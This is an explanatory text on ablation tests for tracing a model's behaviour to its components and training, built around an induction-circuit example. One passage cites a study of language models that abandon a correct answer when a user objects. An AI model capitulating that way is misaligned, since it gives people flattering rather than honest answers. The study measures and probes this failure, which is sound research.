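# Ablation tests for tracing a model's behaviour to its training: necessity tests, frozen-component controls and severing tests

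## The question, the three kinds of test and a running example

In an ablation test, researchers remove one part of a neural network, or replace that part's output with an uninformative value, and measure what changes. The word comes from medicine, where it means the removal of tissue, and the reasoning is close to that of lesion studies on animals. Researchers mostly use these tests to support claims of the form "the model does X because of component C". A component here is any part of a model or its training setup that someone can remove or hold fixed, such as a single attention head, a whole layer, a direction in the space of the network's internal values, or an auxiliary module that exists only during training.

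A statement of that form can mean at least three things. It can mean that the finished model uses C each time it does X. It can mean that C had to be present during training, although the finished model can do X without it. Or it can mean that C itself had to change during training, so a C frozen at its starting values would not have helped. An experiment can settle one of these readings without settling the others.

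A component is *needed in use* if removing it from the finished model removes the behaviour. It is *needed in training* if the behaviour does not form, or forms less often or later, when the component is absent during training.

A neuroscience experiment illustrates the difference clearly. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) trained rats to press a lever twice, with about 700 milliseconds between presses. Each rat masters this task by developing its own very repeatable routine of movements. Before training some of the rats, they silenced the neurons that run from the motor cortex to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement. None of these rats reached the criterion within 30,000 trials, while control animals needed about 18,600 on average. Silencing the same pathway in rats that had already learned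 the skill did not affect their performance, but silencing the neurons that run from the thalamus to the striatum destroyed the learned routine. Testing only the trained animals would have wrongly suggested that the motor cortex pathway played no part in the skill.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, raised the same worry about neural networks in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Some structures in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and some may have mattered only because a later structure depended on them. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra distinguished how a model works from why it works that way, and gave an example from image classifiers. Single neurons in those networks often respond strongly to one class of image, such as cats. The network performs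 better when researchers intervene during training to stop such neurons from developing, even though it is natural to assume that the network needs them.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in those steps. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the intermediate results, which change with the input. The *loss* is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The *gradient* gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and a training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The computer calculates the gradient by working backwards from the loss along the connections of the forward computation. A weight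 with no open path to the loss gets no gradient, so the loss can't change it.

A *seed* is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including the starting weights, so runs with different seeds are repeats of the same experiment. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and keeps one list of numbers for each token position. That list is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in, so the stream at the end is a plain sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of models, write out in full. For a transformer with two layers that contain only attention heads, the sum is:

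h₂ = h₀ + (outputs of the layer-1 heads, computed from h₀) + (outputs of the layer-2 heads, computed from h₁)

Here h₀ is the encoded input, and h₁ is h₀ plus the outputs of the layer-1 heads. Removing a head deletes one term from this sum. Removing a layer-1 head also changes h₁, which can change every output of layer 2.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can draw on. It then adds a weighted sum of the values to the current position's stream, with more weight on positions whose keys better match the query. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other standard part of a transformer layer, works on each position separately.

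### Necessity tests, frozen-component controls and severing tests

A *necessity test* is an ablation that shows whether the behaviour disappears without the component. The experimenter either removes the component from the finished model and runs the model again with no further training, or trains a new model that never has the component. The first form tests whether the finished model relies on the component, and the second tests whether the behaviour develops in training without it. A result from one does not carry over to the other. Barez and colleagues make this distinction for induction heads, a type of attention head that plays a large part in the running example below. Ablating one in the final model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, but not that the formation of the head caused the capability to develop.

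The two forms can give opposite results. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studies a language model that had picked up the behaviour its training texts warned against. The author identified four features, internal signals that were more active in the relevant contexts, and held them at zero while the finished model ran. The behaviour still appeared 88% of the time. Fine-tuning with the identified features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%. The author attributes the difference to redundant pathways that made up for the missing features when the finished model ran. That is plausible, but fine-tuning also changes the model's other weights, so the two experiments differ in more than the timing of the removal.

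A *frozen-component control* is a training run in which the component is present but its weights never change. It tests the third reading, that C itself had to learn during training. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which the weights that produce queries and keys were *frozen from scratch*, meaning that they stayed at their random starting values. Induction heads still formed. Training a model without queries and keys would have answered a different question, because it removes both the mechanism a head uses to choose where to attend and the learning of that mechanism.

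Freezing part of a model can require other changes to an experiment. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes a control that keeps the weights between the input and hidden layer at their starting values and trains only the final readout, to test whether an effect of training order requires the internal representation to change. The main experiment's starting weights, at a scale of 0.01, were so small that noise in the model would have obscured the hidden layer's signal if they had been frozen. The control therefore used a scale of 1.0, so it differs from the main experiment in both the freezing and the size of the starting weights.

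In *clamping*, which is related to freezing, the experimenter holds chosen activations or weights at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. These values can be random or match those of a component that already works perfectly.

A *severing test* cuts one connection and leaves the components at both ends in place. The cut can be in the forward computation, so that one component no longer receives another's output, or in the flow of gradients, so that the output still arrives but no gradient returns through that connection to the component that sent it. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) uses a gradient cut in a language model whose layers write to and read from a shared store. One training control blocks the gradients from a reading layer through what other layers have written. The outputs stayed exactly the same on the models used to check the cut, which confirms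 that it changed only what the layers could learn from one another.

The rat experiment was also close to a severing test, because Wolff and colleagues targeted one pathway and spared much of the rest of the motor cortex. But a clean cut is hard to make in living tissue. They estimate that their method silenced about half of the targeted neurons in the treated areas, and those neurons also branch to other parts of the brain. In an artificial neural network, the experimenter can cut exactly one connection and check that nothing else in the computation has changed.

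### The four-cell design

A component C can be present or absent during training, and present or absent when the finished model runs, which gives four experiments. S(training condition, running condition) is the score on the behaviour of interest. For example, S(with, without) is the score of a model that had C throughout training but runs without it. The baseline is S(with, with), the score of the ordinary model.

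Suppose the task has five equally likely answers, so guessing scores about 20%. The percentages in the table are invented to show the four patterns in pure form.

| Pattern | S(with, with) | S(with, without) | S(without, without) | S(without, with) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier of the behaviour | 95 | 22 | 21 | 24 |
| Training scaffold | 95 | 93 | 21 | 23 |
| Dispensable component | 95 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
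| Learned dependence | 95 | 30 | 94 | 90 |

A *carrier* is needed both in training and in use, so removing it at either stage eliminates the behaviour. A *training scaffold* helps the behaviour form, but the trained model can do without it. Removing a *dispensable* component makes no difference at either stage. In *learned dependence*, the trained model fails without C, but a model trained without C still learns the behaviour. Training could have produced a solution that didn't use C, but it produced one that relies on C because C was there.

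Comparing a single cell with the baseline is not enough to distinguish these patterns. Suppose a laboratory removes C from its finished model and the score falls from 95 to somewhere in the twenties. Either a carrier or learned dependence would produce that fall. If the score stays high, C may be a scaffold or may be dispensable. If the laboratory only retrains without C, a low score fits either a carrier or a scaffold, and a high score fits either a dispensable component or learned dependence.

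A little arithmetic makes the relation between the two experiments exact. Call the fall in score on removal R, the fall on retraining without the component T, and the advantage that remains after removal L:

- R = S(with, with) − S(with, without)
- T = S(with, with) − S(without, without)
- L = S(with, without) − S(without, without)

Then T = R + L. The total effect of never having had the component equals the effect of losing it now plus the effect of what it left behind in the other weights. For the carrier in the table, R is 73 and L is 1. For the scaffold, R is 2 and L is 72, so T is 74 for both. The dispensable component has R = 1 and L = 0, so T is 1. Learned dependence has R = 65 and L = −64, so T is also 1. A negative L means that the model does worse after losing C than it would if it had never had C.

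The remaining cell, S(without, with), is the hardest to fill, because it requires inserting C into a model trained without it. If C is a fixed operation with no weights, the experimenter can switch it on. If C has weights, they usually have to come from another model, and the host network may be unable to use the transplanted part's output. A low score in this cell is therefore weak evidence, but a high score, when S(without, without) is low, is strong evidence that C supplies the behaviour by itself, whatever the rest of the network learned. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) fills all four cells for one fixed operation with no weights.

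Real scores are rarely as clear-cut as those in the table. *PATS* (2026) measures L directly for a component outside the network, a bank of skills that supports a language-model agent during training. When tested without the skills on ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks, agents succeeded in 80.71% of tasks if they had trained with the skills and 73.57% if they had not. An L of about 7 percentage points suggests that the skill bank was a scaffold in the table's sense, but that it only improved a behaviour that would have formed anyway.

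Averages can also mislead. If half the runs reach 95% and half stay at 20%, the mean is 57.5%, which no run scored. Keskin (2026), in *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, avoids this problem by counting successful runs. The study simulates a network of 2,000 recurrently connected spiking neurons and adds 40 cells, modelled on a rare type of brain cell, that connect the input directly to the output. With the extra cells, 49 of 50 runs learned the task, compared with 35 of 50 without them. Mean accuracy over all runs would not have shown that the extra cells made success more likely but left successful runs about as accurate as before.

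Keskin's results contain more than one of the four patterns. When Keskin removed the cells from 20 trained networks, 16 showed no change, while one dropped from 98.9% accuracy to 62.0%. With one seed, the network reached 99.5% if it never had the cells, but 53.0%, close to chance on this two-class task, if the cells were removed after five passes through the training data. Training continued after the removal, so this is not quite the design's S(with, without), but it is still a good example of a dependence that formed because the component was available. It also shows why "scaffold" or "carrier" may describe C in one training run and not in the next.

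The table does not cover a component that does harm, where S(without, without) is above the baseline, as with Saphra's class-selective neurons. It also cannot show whether C had to learn, because C is either fully trainable or missing in all four cells. A frozen-component control tests this by adding a third training condition. Suppose the baseline is 95, the score without C is 21, and the score with C frozen from scratch is 93. Then training needed C to be present but did not need C to learn. If the frozen run also scores about 21, an untrained C was not enough.

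The design also works for connections, with "intact" and "cut" in place of "with" and "without". *Universal Test-Time Training* does something similar by running two models, one trained normally and one trained with the gradient cut, with certain routes between layers closed in both.

### A running example: the induction circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a transformer so small that a run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. The experiment is well suited to all of these tests because researchers can remove, freeze or clamp any part of the model and retrain it as often as they like. It is now an old experiment, and its results may not hold for large language models.

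The task is to label an image of a handwritten character, taken from a collection called Omniglot, using two labelled examples. Each input has five tokens: an image, its label, an image from another class, its label, and a query image from one of the two classes. The network has to give the query's label. If letters stand for image classes and digits for labels, an input might be A 0 B 1 A, and the right answer would be 0.

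The labels are redrawn for every sequence, so class A may have the label 0 in one and 3 in the next. Memorising which label belongs to which class doesn't help, so the model has to work out the answer from the sequence. The task therefore requires *in-context learning*, which means using examples in the input to solve a task without changing the weights. The standard setting has 50 classes with one image each and five labels, which gives 78,400 different training sequences. Singh and colleagues kept 100 other classes and a fifth of the label pairs for testing.

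The model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. An image-recognition network, trained beforehand and then kept fixed, converts each picture into numbers. The loss depends only on the answer at the last position.

Guessing among all five labels would give 20% accuracy. The network soon reaches about 50% and stays there for a long time, with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A network that puts probability ½ on each of the two labels in the sequence has a loss of −log ½, which is log 2, and is right half the time. So the network has learned that the answer is one of those two labels, but cannot yet tell which. Then the loss drops suddenly almost to zero and accuracy rises to 99.99%. The network also does well on classes and label pairs it has never seen, which rules out memorisation.

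The sudden drop coincides with the formation of an *induction circuit*, which works in two steps. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A:

1. A *previous-token head* in layer 1 attends, at each label, to the image just before it, and copies information about that image into the label's residual stream. The stream at the label 0 now also contains "preceded by A", and the stream at the label 1 contains "preceded by B".
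2. An *induction head* in layer 2 forms a query from the final image, A, and compares it with keys made from what the previous-token head wrote. The match is at the label 0. The head attends there and copies the label to the output.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Singh and colleagues measure how strongly a head does this by subtracting the attention from the query image to the incorrect label from its attention to the correct one. All eight heads in layer 2 develop the behaviour to some degree. Head 3 is the strongest and the first to emerge.

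They also divide the circuit more finely, into five computations:

- attending to the previous token;
- copying it forward;
- reading the query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream;
- matching query to key;
- copying the label to the output.

Researchers note that presumably neither a previous-token head nor an induction head lowers the loss without the other, and they often give this as the reason the change is so abrupt.

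Before this experiment, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are linked to in-context learning in transformers of any size. Earlier work by the same group had found the heads in two-layer models and linked them to in-context learning there. The 2022 paper used a broader measure of in-context learning, the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. This difference is more negative the more the earlier text improves the model's predictions. In the 34 transformers they studied, those with more than one layer acquired most of this ability in a short window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. Their evidence included ablations and changes to the architecture that moved the window. They judged the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models. For large models with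 MLPs they had mainly correlations, so some other cause could have produced both changes.

In the small network, each reading of "because" can be tested by experiment. Let C be Head 3. The baseline S(with, with) is 99.99%. Removing Head 3 from the trained network lowers this by about one percentage point, so the head is either a scaffold or dispensable. Telling which requires training a network without it. Freezing layer 1 from the start of training tests whether the previous-token heads had to learn. Cutting the connection from their output to the induction head's keys, with all the heads left in place, tests whether the induction head depends on what they write. Failures are also informative in this task, because a network that ends at 20% has learned nothing useful, while one that ends at 50% has learned to choose between the labels in the sequence but not to find the match.

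## Removing a component from the trained model

Removing a component from the finished model measures R in the four-cell design, the fall in score on removal. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the behaviour, the inputs that call for it, and the metric.
2. Choose the component.
3. Choose the value that will replace the component's output.
4. Run the same ablation on matched controls.
5. Report the effect together with its spread, across inputs and across controls.

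A researcher who chooses a metric or a replacement value after seeing the results has many chances to find a combination that makes the component look important.

### The metric and the component

Accuracy is a poor metric when an ablation does heavy damage, because the scores fall so low that they have little room to differ. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed whole layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. It has 18 layers of linear attention, a variant that uses less compute, and 6 of ordinary attention. Mean accuracy on five benchmarks fell from about 0.48 to 0.202 without the linear layers and to 0.210 without the ordinary ones. The difference was much larger in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rose from 7.6 to 268,337 without the linear layers and to 625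 without the ordinary ones.

A metric that subtracts one loss from another, such as the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used, can also mislead. When they removed heads that were not induction heads, in-context learning usually seemed to improve. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of language or the earlier text. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the model gains more from the earlier text, so the score improves even though the model has got worse. Reporting both losses alongside the difference would expose this.

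The component should be no larger than the claim. Skipping a layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B removes its MLP as well as its attention, so the damage can't be put down to attention alone. Researchers can also remove something smaller than a head, such as a direction in activation space. If d is a vector of length 1 along that direction, they replace each activation vector h with

h′ = h − (h · d)d

This subtracts the part of h that lies along d and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

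### What to put in the component's place

Later layers expect a number from every component, so "removing" one always means giving them some other number. Let A(x) be the component's output on input x, and let M(x, a) be the model's output on x when the experimenter sets the component to a. The intact model is then M(x, A(x)). The damage is the average loss between the ablated and the intact outputs:

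Δ = E[ L( M(X, a), M(X, A(X)) ) ]

E is the average over inputs X from the task, and L is a loss that equals zero when the two outputs agree. A common alternative is to compare the ablated output with the correct answers.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the component writes nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X′)], its average output over the task | How much does the model rely on the way the output varies between inputs? |
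| Resample ablation | A(X′), its output on another input drawn at random | What happens if the component reports on the wrong input? |
| Optimal ablation | a\* = the constant a that makes Δ smallest | How well can the rest of the model do without any information about this input from the component? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last method and explained why the others tend to overstate a component's importance. Replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways. *Deletion*, which a test of importance is meant to measure, removes information that later layers needed. *Spoofing* adds information that is false or conflicts with what the other components supply, and can push later layers into states that never arose in training.

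To illustrate the difference, suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and the next step subtracts 10, so the final output is −1 or +1. Let L be the squared difference from the intact output.

- Zero ablation always gives −10. The squared errors are 81 and 121, so Δ is 101.
- Mean ablation always gives 0, so Δ is 1.
- Resample ablation gives the right value half the time and the opposite value otherwise. The squared errors are 0 and 4, so Δ is 2.
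- For any constant a, Δ is (a − 10)² + 1. The best constant is 10, so optimal ablation also gives 1.

The component carries the same information in all four calculations. The extra 100 under zero ablation comes entirely from removing the constant 10, which carried no information about the input. Here the mean and the optimal constant are equal because the next step is linear, but in a real network they generally differ.

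Optimal ablation can't do more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. Each of those replaces A(x) with a value that doesn't depend on x, either one constant or a random choice among constants. The average damage over several constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with other methods in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They used sentences that name two people, say that one of them gave something to the other, and stop just before the recipient's name. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, about 89% of the apparent effect of zero ablation was spoofing.

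They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from *counterfactual ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Because most of the input stays the same, the replacement conflicts less with the other components, but someone has to design suitable sentence pairs for every task. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. Zero ablation therefore changes the ranking of the components as well as their measured importance.

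Optimal ablation requires finding a\* by gradient descent, separately for each component and task. Because this constant is fitted to the task, it can supply whatever all the task's inputs have in common. A low Δ therefore means that the model did not need the component's information about the particular input, but the component may still contribute something that is the same for every input.

The value used to replace a component's output can decide whether an ablation finds an effect. An independent researcher looked for the attention head behind one feature in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion weights. The feature, which responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase, came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many signals, few of them active at once. Zero-ablating one head in the same layer cut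 the feature's activity by 57%, but mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. With mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the feature's activity by more than about 14%. The two methods agreed in another case, where ablating a different head reduced a different feature's activity by about 30% under both. The study was small, covered a single layer, did not try resample ablation, and took its effect sizes from one run. Still, it is a good reason to repeat a zero-ablation test with mean ablation, which takes little extra work.

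Experimenters must also choose whether to let the rest of the model react to the ablation. Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero but kept every other head's attention pattern (the weights it gives to earlier positions) as it was in an intact run. In a model without MLPs, the remaining computation is then linear apart from a rescaling step, so the ablation amounts to subtracting every term that passes through the head. However, a previous-token head matters mainly because it changes where an induction head attends, and this method misses that effect because it freezes the attention patterns.

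### Random components as controls

Removing any part of a network may do some harm, so the useful control is to remove a similar part and compare the harm. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, ran this control on induction heads in eight small open models. In each model, the author zero-ablated the head with the highest induction score, measured how much performance fell on an artificial copying task, and did the same for 24 random heads.

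Removing the induction head had an effect 9.57 standard deviations above the average for random heads in OPT-125M, 4.25 in Pythia-160M and 2.07 in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant. The first three results all have a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible with 24 random heads as controls, because a head chosen at random would have a 1/25 chance of doing more damage than all 24. A p-value of 0.01 would require 99 controls.

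Saldaña Ulloa also removed the whole MLP in the same layer as the induction head, which reduced copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. An MLP is much larger than a head, so this isn't a matched control, and the comparison with random heads still holds. The result rules out the stronger claim that copying depends more on attention than on MLPs, but Saldaña Ulloa claims only that induction heads play a causal part.

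A single outlier can make the average of a few random controls misleading. Borobia and colleagues compared removing the six ordinary attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B with removing five random sets of six layers. Perplexity was 625 without the attention layers and averaged 41,154 across the random sets, with a standard deviation of 81,609. By that average, the attention layers look 66 times less harmful to remove than random ones. But one random set, which included the model's first layer, reached 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. Removing the attention layers did more damage than the average of those four.

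The first layer uses linear attention, so it could not have been in the targeted set. A fairer control would have matched the layers' positions as well as their number. With so few draws, reporting every value is also better than reporting a mean and standard deviation.

### Controls for specificity

Removing a component can harm a behaviour more than removing any of the random controls, even if the component has no special connection to that behaviour, because it may be necessary for everything the model does. One check is to measure an unrelated ability before and after the ablation. Saldaña Ulloa used the difference between how well Pythia-160M predicts real words and how well it predicts impossible strings of letters. Removing the top induction head harmed copying, but this difference went from 4.324 to 4.361 bits per byte, so the removal did not harm the model's knowledge of spelling.

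In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied a stricter check to five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. A *circuit* is the set of parts that seem responsible for a task. To find each circuit, they used two automatic methods to estimate the importance of each part, and kept the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs, and again with individual neurons inside the MLPs.

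Their measure of necessity has a random control built in:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The test compares removing the circuit with removing a random set of parts from outside it, equal in number and of the same types. Suppose the intact model scores 80%, and its score falls to 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit. Necessity is then (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. The circuits passed this test for most tasks.

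The researchers then tested two further properties. *Consistency* is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the circuit for the whole task. *Specificity* is how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. The figures below are for the two methods of estimating importance.

| Parts of the circuit | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points of accuracy) |
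|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 |
| Single neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 |

Removing the heads and MLPs of the addition circuit, for example, tended to harm an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. The neuron circuits were far more specific, but they varied so much between examples that they hardly describe the task as a whole. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for the main results and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

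A comparison with random components supports the claim that a task needs these components more than it needs arbitrary ones. Claiming that they are specific to that task also requires a comparison with other tasks' circuits. A component-level circuit for addition partly passed this second test. Removing only the components that were in the addition circuit and not in the other circuit being compared lowered accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

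A direction in activation space that failed an earlier check can serve as a negative control for removing other directions. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, studied models that give a correct answer and then switch to a wrong one when the user objects. In each model, they looked for a direction that separates cases where the model switches from cases where it keeps its answer. A direction passed validation if, on held-out questions, it ranked a switching case above a holding case at least 70% of the time and beat a threshold from shuffled labels. They then removed directions from three models and measured how much the rate of switching changed.

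| Model | Validation score | Change in switching rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

The intervals come from resampling whole questions 2,000 times, because conversations that share a question are not independent. Resampling single conversations would probably have made the intervals too narrow.

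Aamir and Bin Adil take the failed direction's lack of effect as evidence that the ablation doesn't simply disturb any model it is applied to, but this control has two weaknesses. First, the two Qwen intervals overlap, and the estimates differ by only 2.7 points. Based on a rough calculation from the interval widths, the uncertainty on that difference is about 5 points either way, so the data don't establish that one ablation worked better than the other. Second, the control comes from a different model. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B in the same way would have been a closer match.

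### Removing one head, and removing all but one

Most of the direct evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning comes from removing heads one at a time. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times, across many checkpoints of their small models. In the small models without MLPs, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning, from the start of its sudden improvement to the end of training.

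MLPs make such results harder to interpret. Removing a head can shift the input to an MLP neuron so far that the neuron stops working properly, even if the head did nothing useful, which is the same fault as the missing 10 in the invented case. Ablation can also understate a head's importance if an MLP draws on two heads but works well enough with one. The researchers ran no ablations on their largest models because the compute required grows faster than model size. A model ten times larger has about twice as many heads, and each ablation takes ten times as much compute.

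In the running example, Singh and colleagues removed each of the eight layer-2 heads in turn from the trained network. Accuracy fell slightly without Head 3 and hardly changed when any other head was removed. Taken alone, this suggests that the network depends little on any of its induction heads.

They then reversed the test, switching off all the layer-2 heads except one. Head 3 alone reached 98%, and several other heads also did well by themselves. Heads with greater induction strength were more accurate on their own, a relationship that removing one head at a time had almost completely hidden. The seven weaker heads together did about as well as Head 3 alone.

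The second test explains why the first, which removed one head at a time, found so little. If Head 3 can do the task almost alone, removing any one of the other seven heads should leave accuracy high, whether or not that head was working.

Accuracy near its ceiling also makes the heads' contributions hard to see. Logits are a model's scores for the possible answers before it turns them into probabilities, and Singh and colleagues found that the heads' contributions to them roughly add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct label's logit is 8 higher than the other label's, and that Head 3 supplies 4 of this and the other seven heads supply the rest. The probability of the correct label is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 99.97%. Removing either half lowers it to 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%, a drop of less than two percentage points. The loss, however, rises more than fiftyfold, from about 0.0003 to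 0.018.

Removing a single component tests whether it is necessary, which is different from whether it is sufficient. A component is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when the experimenter keeps only that component and removes the alternatives. Head 3 is close to sufficient but is not necessary. No single head in the layer is necessary, although the layer as a whole should be, since an induction circuit needs heads in two layers. Removing heads in groups can reveal this shared necessity, while single removals can't. Removing heads from the trained model doesn't show whether the network needed several heads to learn the task.

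Whether a component is sufficient depends on which other components stay in place. Head 3 reached 98% with all of layer 1 intact, including three previous-token heads. Those three also overlap in function, since each was enough to lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. In an all-but-one test, a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. Setting seven heads to zero gives the rest of the network very unusual inputs, so a low score might only mean that the ablation broke something. A score of 98% is hard to explain unless the remaining head can do the task without the other seven.

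When removing a single component has little effect, that component may not contribute to the behaviour, others may perform the same function alongside it, or others may change what they do once it is gone, which is known as self-repair. Singh and colleagues warn that researchers who rely only on single removals may wrongly dismiss parts of a network that perform the function.

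## When the rest of the model makes up for what was removed

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, because removing a component changes the inputs to later ones. In the running example, the other layer-2 heads can't compensate for the loss of Head 3 in this way, because they run in parallel with it and never receive its output, so they only overlap with it in function. In a deeper model, a small ablation effect can come from either overlap or self-repair.

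Suppose component A adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and component B, in a later layer, adds 4 only when A's contribution is missing.

| Removed | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | – | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | – | 4 |
| Both | – | – | 0 |

Removing either component changes nothing, and removing both destroys the behaviour. In single removals, B looks exactly like a component that never does anything.

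### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

An early case came from GPT-2 small and the name-completion task that Li and Janson later used. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads called name-movers copy "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues, who mapped this circuit, found that when they removed the name-movers, other heads, which they called backup name-movers, did more of the copying.

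McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a model with 7 billion weights. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how far that logit falls when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets everything after it react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, since an ablation can also damage later layers.

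Two changes accounted for the gap. A later attention layer contributed more than before, which the researchers named the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The 7-billion-weight model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training. Self-repair in this model must therefore have a cause other than dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the source of backup heads.

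Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. With DE for the head's direct effect and Δ for the change on ablation, their formula is:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed, so removing the head raised the right token's logit and improved the prediction.

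Some of this repair doesn't require any other head or MLP to change its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that is left. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after, and no other component reacts:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

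If, for illustration, the logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% rescaling therefore offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair, and conclude that it is unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Conditional co-ablation

If a backup matters only after something else has gone, the obvious way to find it is to remove the other thing first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into an algorithm:

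1. Choose the primary set S, the components already known to support the behaviour.
2. In the intact model, remove each other component u by itself and measure how far the outputs move.
3. Remove all of S together. Using this damaged model as the new reference, remove each u again and measure how far the outputs move.
4. Rank the components by how much their effect grew between steps 2 and 3.
5. Remove S once more, hold the top candidates at the outputs they had in the intact model, and measure how much more of the behaviour disappears.

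The measure in steps 2 and 3 is a squared change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. The last step tests whether the candidates really carry the repair, because a frozen component can't react to the loss of S. If m is the score on the behaviour:

repair(u | S) = m(S removed) − m(S removed, u frozen)

In the two-component example, removing A leaves a score of 4. If B is also frozen at its intact output of 0, the score falls to 0, so B's repair is 4.

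Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name-completion circuit. Their score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, and the intact model scored 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name-movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does almost twice the damage expected from the single removals. The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a ranking by single ablation and 50% for chance. The ranking was less accurate at the top, with four of the eight backups in the first eight places and six in the first twenty.

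The ranking also depended on which heads were in S. When the researchers tried 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name-movers for depth and size of effect on the outputs, the figure fell to about 40%. Freezing the eight top-ranked heads lowered the score by a further 0.90, against 0.27 for eight random heads. But freezing eight heads chosen only because their activity varies with that of the name-movers lowered it by 1.97, so a larger drop doesn't mean that a set matches the true backups better.

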